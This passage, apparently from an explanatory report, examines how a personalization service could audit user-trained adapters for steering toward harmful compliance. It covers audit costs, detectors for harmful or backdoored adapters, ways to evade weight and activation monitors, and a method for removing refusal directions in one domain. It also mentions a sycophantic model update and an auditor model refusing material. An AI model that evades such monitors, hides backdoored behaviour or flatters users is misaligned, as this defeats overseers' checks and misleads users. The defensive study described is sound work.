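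A single audit that used both the data and questioning of the model took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1 percent of the average $120 that the researchers paid for a tuning job. Ten audits would cost at least $10. Training a small adapter on 252 items costs far less than $120, so for personalization the audit could easily cost more than the training. A service with 100,000 users and monthly updates would pay about $100,000 a month to audit each update once. It would probably audit only the users whom cheaper checks flagged, plus a random sample of the rest.

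### How far this carries over to one user

The 56.2 percent is an average over eight kinds of attack that the researchers chose, so a different selection would change it. With all tools, the auditor caught each kind at least some of the time, but it caught subliminal learning least often. None of the eight cases is a slow drift caused by one person's preferences. All eight came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so the study did not cover votes, reward models or memory.

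One harmful file had only ten items, but others had between 1,000 and 20,000. An agent can read all of a 252-item file, so it doesn't need to sample, but the signal in such a file is weaker. A skew in 25 votes means little without a reference group, whereas a hidden instruction that appears in every item is easy to recognize once seen.

Detection rates also depend on the choice of auditor. When auditors had the data and could question the model, OpenAI's o3 had a detection rate of 16.6 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with 20.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B rarely gave a harmless model a high score, but it also failed to draw out the harmful behavior. The researchers did not use the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A service therefore needs to check that its auditor will carry out the tests.

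All of these models are now old, and newer ones are better at reviewing data. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 always flagged three earlier kinds of harmful dataset from the data alone, but almost never flagged preference pairs that looked like an ordinary effort to reduce unnecessary refusals. The novelist's votes look just like such an effort, so her file will still need the model test even if a better model reviews the data. For votes on refusals, the model test may be the only check that works.

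Adapted tests will probably also outperform fixed ones for single users, because their advantage comes from a simple mechanism. But a service should not base its plans on the specific detection rates.

### Comparing weights before and after training

Egler and colleagues suggest that future auditors should also be able to look inside the model. A service that trains the novelist's adapter already has the exact change in weights, the product BA. Examining that change requires no test prompts, so the result doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right request.

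Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, describe such a check, called TRACE. They first train reference adapters of three kinds, which learn only to comply with harmful requests, only to refuse them, or only to give ordinary help. Averaging the weight changes of the first kind gives μ_C. The averages of the other two, combined in equal parts, give μ_N. TRACE then approximates the weight change of an unknown adapter as a mixture of the two and computes a score:

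$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

The coefficients γ are the nonnegative numbers that give the closest fit. If they are 0.2 for harmful compliance and 0.6 for the rest, the score is 0.25. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, adapters trained on data with a larger harmful share almost always got a higher score, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data was harmful.

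The most convincing experiment used pairs of adapters trained on identical prompts, one to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.988, so its scores depend on what the model learned to do, not merely on the presence of harmful text. The scores also rose with measured harmful compliance (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93).

This work is closer in scale to the novelist's case than the auditing study is. Each of the main adapters learned from 100 examples, and four to eight reference adapters of each kind were enough. A service could therefore train 12 to 24 small reference adapters once for each shared model and compare every user's adapter with them.

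TRACE detects only the kinds of harm for which it has references. On models that turn harmful after a trigger phrase, its AUROC was 0.232, so it mostly ranked them below the harmless ones. Adding references for that kind of model raised the figure to 0.721. Files of harmless items may also be difficult for TRACE. Wang and colleagues found that, in a selected part of the weights, the changes from their harmless-looking data had cosine similarities of only 0.13 and 0.23 with the changes from two harmful datasets. Ordinary training on the same examples gave 0.04 and 0.20.

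### Weight changes from votes

TRACE's references were trained on example answers, and training on votes may change a model's weights differently. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Fourteen were trained by direct preference optimization on 200 comparisons each, with the votes reversed. The reversed votes favored harmful answers in eight of these adapters and unhelpful answers in the other six. Paul measured the size of each weight change, how it was spread over different directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of healthy adapters.

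A simple classifier using these features separated healthy adapters from altered ones perfectly. However, all the healthy adapters were trained on example answers and none on ordinary votes, so the classifier may partly have detected the training method. It also perfectly separated adapters trained on the two kinds of reversed votes, which is a fairer comparison because the training method was the same, but that test included only five adapters. Healthy adapters trained on ordinary votes, which were not tested, matter most to a personalization service because nearly all its users vote honestly.

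When Paul applied the classifier to adapters made by a different method, its AUROC was 0.00, meaning it rated all of them as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed votes. Those adapters could no longer write coherent text, so the failure may be less general than it looks. It is still a good reason to build the references with the training method the service uses for its users.

### Comparing activations, and what happened in a retest

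*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares activations instead. It runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and the tuned model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, drops the features that reflect writing style, and measures how much change is left. On a model with half a billion parameters, it perfectly separated harmless tuning from tuning with 1 percent harmful examples. The result closest to personalization is for small adapters, in which B has only four columns, where the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86.

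Bao and colleagues tried several earlier checks on their own adapters.

| Check | What it examines | AUROC reported by its developers | AUROC in the tests by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's features | Weights | 1.00 for the same training method | 0.63–0.68 |
| CANARY | Activations | 1.00, or 0.82–0.86 with small adapters | 0.66–0.73 |
| Size of the weight change | Weights | | 0.64–0.74 |
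| TRACE | Weights | 0.91–1.00 | |

The two published methods did no better than measuring the size of the weight change. Bao and colleagues had to adapt these methods to their own setup, and developers of a new method have little reason to make competing methods perform as well as they can. But the gap is large. TRACE's figures also come from its developers' own tests, so another team might find it less accurate.

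Two studies differ on whether a model's weights reveal hidden behavior. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned and harmless adapters in three small models. In *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), the weight changes of a poisoned model and a harmless control followed almost the same pattern, and the size of the changes did not distinguish the two.

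For ordinary personalization, a simpler measurement may be enough. A service could measure how far each new adapter moves the activations for harmful requests toward compliance, as *DataShield* did, and use the result to decide which adapters need a longer test. However, nobody has shown how well this measurement predicts harmful answers for a single user.

### Controls and evasion

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares weight, activation and output methods on the same models with hidden behaviors. The researchers translated each difference between the tuned model and the original into a ranked list of words, then checked how high a word naming the hidden behavior ranked. The best method, which uses weights, ranked such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This scoring requires knowing the word in advance, so the researchers present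 it as a way to compare methods, not to detect hidden behaviors. An auditor could still read the lists for clues.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also found some ways to hide a behavior from the activation and output methods and other ways to hide it from the weight methods. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. These evasions require control over the training procedure or the weights, which a user who supplies only votes and documents doesn't have. The internal checks are therefore more promising for personalization than for adapters that people download from strangers.

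For every altered model, the researchers also trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the controls, so they reflected the prompts and not the hidden behavior. A service could similarly train a second adapter on the novelist's file without her 25 refusal pairs. If the two adapters differed more than adapters from two training runs on the same file, the difference would come from those pairs.

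## Setting thresholds and acting on a flag

An audit like those Egler and colleagues tested can cost more than training the adapter it examines, so a service with a million users has to run cheap checks on everyone and expensive ones on a few. It also has to decide what to do about flagged users, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

### What runs when, and what it costs

| Check | Runs on | Monthly cost for a million users | Decides |
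|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Every item, on arrival | Free with OpenAI's endpoint, otherwise the service's own computing | Whether the item enters the file |
| Count of votes on refusals | Every update, before training | About $30,000 | Who gets an audit |
| Fixed test, 330 harmful and 330 harmless requests | Every update, after training | About $200,000 for judging, plus the cost of generating the answers | Whether to release the adapter |
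| Audit with a test adapted to the file | Users with a suspicious count | $1 or more per audit | Whether the fixed test missed something |
| Human review | Cases that could cost a user the account | Staff time | What happens to the account |

These estimates assume that every user adds 50 comparisons and gets one update a month, and that labeling 1,000 answers costs 30 cents, as it did in Kireyev's study. The actual cost should be lower because many users will add too few comparisons to need a monthly update.

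The $1 price covers only the simpler audit, which runs no tests and detected 20.3 percent of harmful jobs at a 1 percent false-positive rate. The audit with all the tools detected 56.2 percent and costs more, but Egler and colleagues don't give its price.

Ranking items by their likely effect on the model can wait until a test has failed, because ranking 12,000 files at 15 seconds each would take about 50 hours on one GPU.

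### A million audits

Suppose the service audits everybody with the full set of tools. If a share π of users is steering, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 1 in 1,000 of a million users is steering, the audits catch 562 of the 1,000 steering users and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 others, so about 5 percent of the flags are correct. If 1 in 100 is steering, the audits catch 5,620 and wrongly flag 9,900, so about 36 percent are correct. These figures hold only if steering by votes is as detectable as the fine-tuning attacks in the study, which nobody has shown.

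A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. With the threshold at 10, the audits would catch only about 62 of the 1,000 steering users. Having no false alarms in 100 audits doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, the service would still flag 999 honest users, and only about 6 percent of its flags would be correct.

Whether 5 percent is good enough depends on what the service does after a flag. At that rate, it flags about 18 honest users for each steering user it catches. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second test that the user never notices, but it is indefensible if the service closes flagged accounts.

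### A ratings check first

The service can use the vote count to choose whom to audit. Suppose this selects 80 percent of steering users and 1.12 percent of honest users, which is the share of honest users who would vote against 20 refusals out of 20 in the earlier example. Among 1 million users, 1,000 of them steering, it selects 800 steering users and about 11,200 honest ones. The audit then catches about 450 of the steering users and wrongly flags about 112 of the honest ones.

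The service now runs 12,000 audits instead of a million, and about 80 percent of its flags are correct. But it catches only 45 percent of the 1,000 steering users, because 200 never reach the audit and the audit misses another 350.

The calculation assumes that the audit is no more likely to flag honest users with suspicious vote counts than other honest users, which is doubtful. An honest user who votes against every refusal gives the auditor a file full of such votes and probably an adapter that refuses less, and both will raise the risk score. The 1 percent figure comes from models tuned on data such as questions about proteins and texts in Kashmiri, so it doesn't apply to these users. These users also aren't rare, at least if the service's users vote like those on LMArena.

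The table shows what happens if the audit is more likely to flag honest users who dislike refusals.

| Audit's false-positive rate among honest users passed on | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 | 80% |
| 5% | 559 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,119 | 29% |
| 30% | 3,357 | 12% |

Repeating the check every month makes this worse, because last month's votes stay in the file and the same people go to audit each time. Even with a monthly false-positive rate of 1 percent and independent errors, the service would wrongly flag about 1,270 of these 11,200 honest users at least once in a year.

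The 80 percent is also an assumption, and auditing a random sample of the other users wouldn't test it, because only about 2 in 10,000 of them would be steering. The service could instead have its own staff steer 50 test accounts and see how many of them the count passes on. If it passes on 40, the true rate for that style of steering is probably between 66 and 90 percent. Real users may steer in ways the staff didn't think of.

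### Whether the user meant it, and whether the adapter is unsafe

Both calculations count a flag as wrong if the user is honest. But an honest user's adapter can still be unsafe, in which case the flag correctly identifies an unsafe model.

In one audit of the model tuned on Alpaca, the auditor asked for ways to destroy property, writing the request in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The original model decoded the request and refused. The tuned model listed eight ways, such as vandalism and arson, but gave no instructions for carrying them out. Flagging this job would wrongly accuse the customer, but it would correctly identify that the model had lost a refusal, though not a very important one.

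Egler and colleagues allow for this distinction by saying that a provider must not disrupt legitimate customers, except those whose tuning is accidentally harmful. The auditor's instructions also concern effects, namely whether the model still refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be useful, and whether the problem extends beyond one domain.

| | Adapter is unsafe | Adapter is safe |
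|---|---|---|
| User was steering | Withhold the update and review the account | Release the update and keep testing |
| User was not steering | Withhold the update and explain why | Release the update |

The decision about the update is the same in both rows, so the service can make it without judging anybody's motives.

Effects are also easier to establish. Suppose 5 percent of adapters now each answer 6 percent of harmful requests, up from 2 percent. A one-sided test with 330 prompts flags 84 percent of these adapters and 5 percent of the rest. Among a million adapters, that is 42,000 correct flags and 47,500 false ones. If the service retests the flagged adapters with 330 new prompts, about 35,300 correct flags and 2,400 false ones remain, so 94 percent of the remaining flags are correct.

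Independence is a more reasonable assumption here because most errors come from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, and the second test uses new prompts and new answers. A judge that misreads one user's style would still make the same mistake in both tests.

Intent matters when the service considers closing an account or reporting someone. The votes are poor evidence of intent, much weaker than the requests the user makes once the assistant refuses less. The service can see those requests by monitoring the assistant in use.

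### Dropping, down-weighting or reversing votes

When an update fails, the service can change the data and train again. The novelist's 22 votes against refusals and 3 votes for them show how much the choice of data changes matters. The table uses the earlier example of a reward model that starts at 88 percent.

| Treatment of the 22 votes against refusals | Chance that the refusal is preferred |
|---|---|
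| Full weight | 66% |
| Half weight | 77% |
| Quarter weight | 83% |
| Dropped | 88% |
| Reversed | 90% |

Dropping votes is simple and easy to explain, but the novelist's assistant would learn nothing from her 22 fair complaints. This approach is easier to justify for votes against refusals of openly harmful requests, since training on those votes directly rewards harmful answers, but the novelist has no such votes. Dropping votes also does not address documents or a general taste for directness.

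Reducing the weight of flagged data keeps part of what the user asked for. The right weight depends on the training run, so the service has to choose one, retrain the model and test it again. A useful variant is to cap the total weight of each user's votes against refusals. If the cap is ten votes, casting 200 has no more influence than casting ten.

Reversing votes worked well on pooled data, where 1,000 reversals raised a reward model's safety score by 37 points. It is hard to defend for a single user. If the novelist's votes were reversed, her complaints about refusals would make her assistant more likely to refuse mild requests.

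The same votes can also distort a service's choice of shared model. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ranking with the unsafe votes reversed, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A service that picks its next model by user votes should exclude votes against justified refusals from that comparison.

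### Limiting what training can change

The service can also let users personalize only certain low-risk traits, as Movva and colleagues did with the choice between paragraphs and lists. The next most divisive feature in their data was whether a requested draft should be prose or a template. Both traits are safe to personalize and would matter to a novelist.

However, a model built from named features captures her taste less well than an ordinary reward model would. Averaged over the datasets, the named-feature model predicted votes with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the ordinary reward model.

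The service can allow more freedom by adding a shared safety model's reward to each user's personal reward. Suppose the novelist's reward model scores compliant answers 0.9 higher than refusals, while the shared model scores refusals 5 higher for openly harmful requests and scores both responses equally for mild ones. The total reward is then 4.1 higher for refusing the harmful requests and 0.9 higher for answering the mild ones, as both she and the service want.

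This fails if the shared model rates a harmful request as mild, or if the personal reward grows large enough to outweigh the shared model's score. OpenAI suspected something like the second failure after its sycophantic update of April 2025. Capping the personal reward, for instance at 3, would prevent that failure here.

*RefusalGuard* puts the limit inside the model. Its adapter leaves the weights alone and learns small edits to the activations. Before training, the method finds a few directions in the activations that are associated with refusing. If an edit changes the activations from h to h̃, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along those directions, training minimizes

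$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

averaged over the edited positions. Suppose an edit is (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects refusals. The penalty is then 9λ, and the change of 4 in the other coordinate costs nothing.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B after training on harmless data. The harmful-compliance rates are ranges over three sets of requests.

| Training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, *RefusalGuard* | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, *RefusalGuard* |
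|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The penalty itself seems to produce the improvement. With λ at 0, the same kind of adapter had a harmful-compliance rate of 41 percent. Raising λ to 0.1 cut the rate to 12 percent and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about one point. At 0.5, the rate was 7 percent, the same as before training, and the reduction in performance was about three points.

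Some of the safety figures are inconsistent, though. After the math training, the paper counts at most 5 percent of answers as harmful, yet it reports that about a quarter received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. The paper also doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests. If the protected directions also control those refusals, the method would block the change the novelist voted for. The method suits users who want a different style better than users who want fewer refusals, and nobody has tried it on votes.

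### Going back, human review and appeal

The quickest response to a failed test is to keep serving the last adapter that passed. The novelist then loses only a month of learning. Azure's rule against deploying a model that fails its test has much the same effect.

The previous adapter, however, may be only slightly better than the new one. If her adapter's harmful-compliance rate has risen by a point a month and the limit is 5 percent, the version that passed last month may already be at 5 percent. The service should therefore keep several older versions. It also has to change the data or the training before the next update, because the same votes will still be in the file.

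People can't review every flag. At 15 minutes per case, reviewing the 562 flags from the two-stage example would take about 140 hours, and reviewing the 10,552 flags from auditing everybody would take about 2,600. It makes sense to automate decisions about updates and reserve human review for decisions about accounts.

Reviewers can catch errors like the one the auditor made when it mistook the protein data for false medical information. But they may trust a well-written report too much, and reading the file may expose private material, such as an unpublished novel or notes about patients. In most cases the reviewer can start with the test prompts on which the old and new adapters differ. These prompts contain nothing private unless the test used the person's memory.

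When a user appeals a decision about an update, the service can run a larger test on new prompts, say 1,000, and accept the result without having to judge whether the user is honest. It should do this only once per update, because each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass. It can tell the user which kinds of request the new adapter answered, without revealing the prompts. This gives some information to users who are trying to steer the model, but honest users need it to correct mistakes.

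### People with good reasons for fewer refusals

In the two-stage example, the vote count sent about 14 honest users to the second stage for every user trying to steer the model. Many of the honest users would have ordinary professional reasons for their votes. A doctor may need to know the fatal dose of a drug to treat an overdose, a security researcher has to read malicious code to stop it, and a crime writer needs criminals who seem competent.

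Refusals can seriously hinder people whose jobs involve requests that seem harmful. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 on requests that fit the written rules of particular jobs. The model answered only 46 percent of the requests that a game developer's rules allowed, such as insults for a villain, and 67 percent of those that a public prosecutor's rules allowed. Each figure is based on about 50 requests, some of them machine-written, and newer models may refuse less.

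Tan and colleagues propose giving permission openly instead of inferring it from behavior. The provider checks a person's credentials, then loads an adapter that makes the model refuse less in one domain. The adapters stay on the provider's servers, so users can't copy them.

To build one, the researchers compute candidate refusal directions by subtracting the model's average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, at different layers and positions. They remove each direction in turn and measure how often the model then answers requests in the permitted domain and in forbidden ones. They choose a direction r that makes a large difference in the first, a small one in the second, and little difference to harmless prompts. Finally they train a small adapter in one part of the model, with the target activations

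$$h - y\lambda r$$

where h is the original activation, λ sets the strength of the change, and y is 1 for requests in the permitted domain and 0 for everything else. The adapter thus learns to remove the refusal direction in one domain and to change nothing elsewhere. For Llama 3.1 8B this took about four and a half minutes on one GPU.

The table shows how often that model refused expert questions in three fields and general harmful requests.

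| Permitted domain | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The permission works in the intended field but partly extends to others, so a chemist would also get answers to more of the biology questions. The cybersecurity adapter raised compliance with general harmful requests from 0.7 to 14.8 percent, and a service with a sensible post-update test would have to block it. Across the three fields, the answers outside the permitted field were mostly correct. The model answered about 10 percent of those expert questions on average and got 7 percent of all of them right, compared with 45 to 66 percent inside the permitted field. The paper doesn't report a similar check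 for the general requests.

When training lacked examples of what to keep refusing, adapters also weakened refusals outside their intended subject, especially on related subjects. For instance, an adapter for hate speech also weakened refusals about disinformation if the training examples left disinformation out.

A provider can combine permissions by adding the adapters together, so five adapters cover all 31 combinations of five domains. Each adapter's small unwanted effects can also add up, and Tan and colleagues warn that closely related domains may conflict.

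Permissions are easier to test when they come from shared adapters than when personal adapters learn them from ratings. Detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 2 to 3 percent takes roughly 3,800 prompts per adapter. That is impractical for a million personal adapters but easy for five shared ones. A service can also withdraw a permission by unloading the shared adapter, without retraining any personal adapters.

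The weak point is credentials, which Tan and colleagues assume somebody has already verified, though they call verification an open problem. Even a valid chemist's license doesn't establish the person's intentions. Independent security researchers may have no employer to vouch for them, and crime writers don't have licenses.

The novelist can write her scenes without dangerous knowledge. The service could offer every adult a shared adapter for crime in fiction, provided a large test showed that it didn't make the model give more instructions that would work on a real house. The service could then leave her refusal pairs out of her personal training and use the rest of her feedback to learn how she writes. It would still have to test the shared and personal adapters together.
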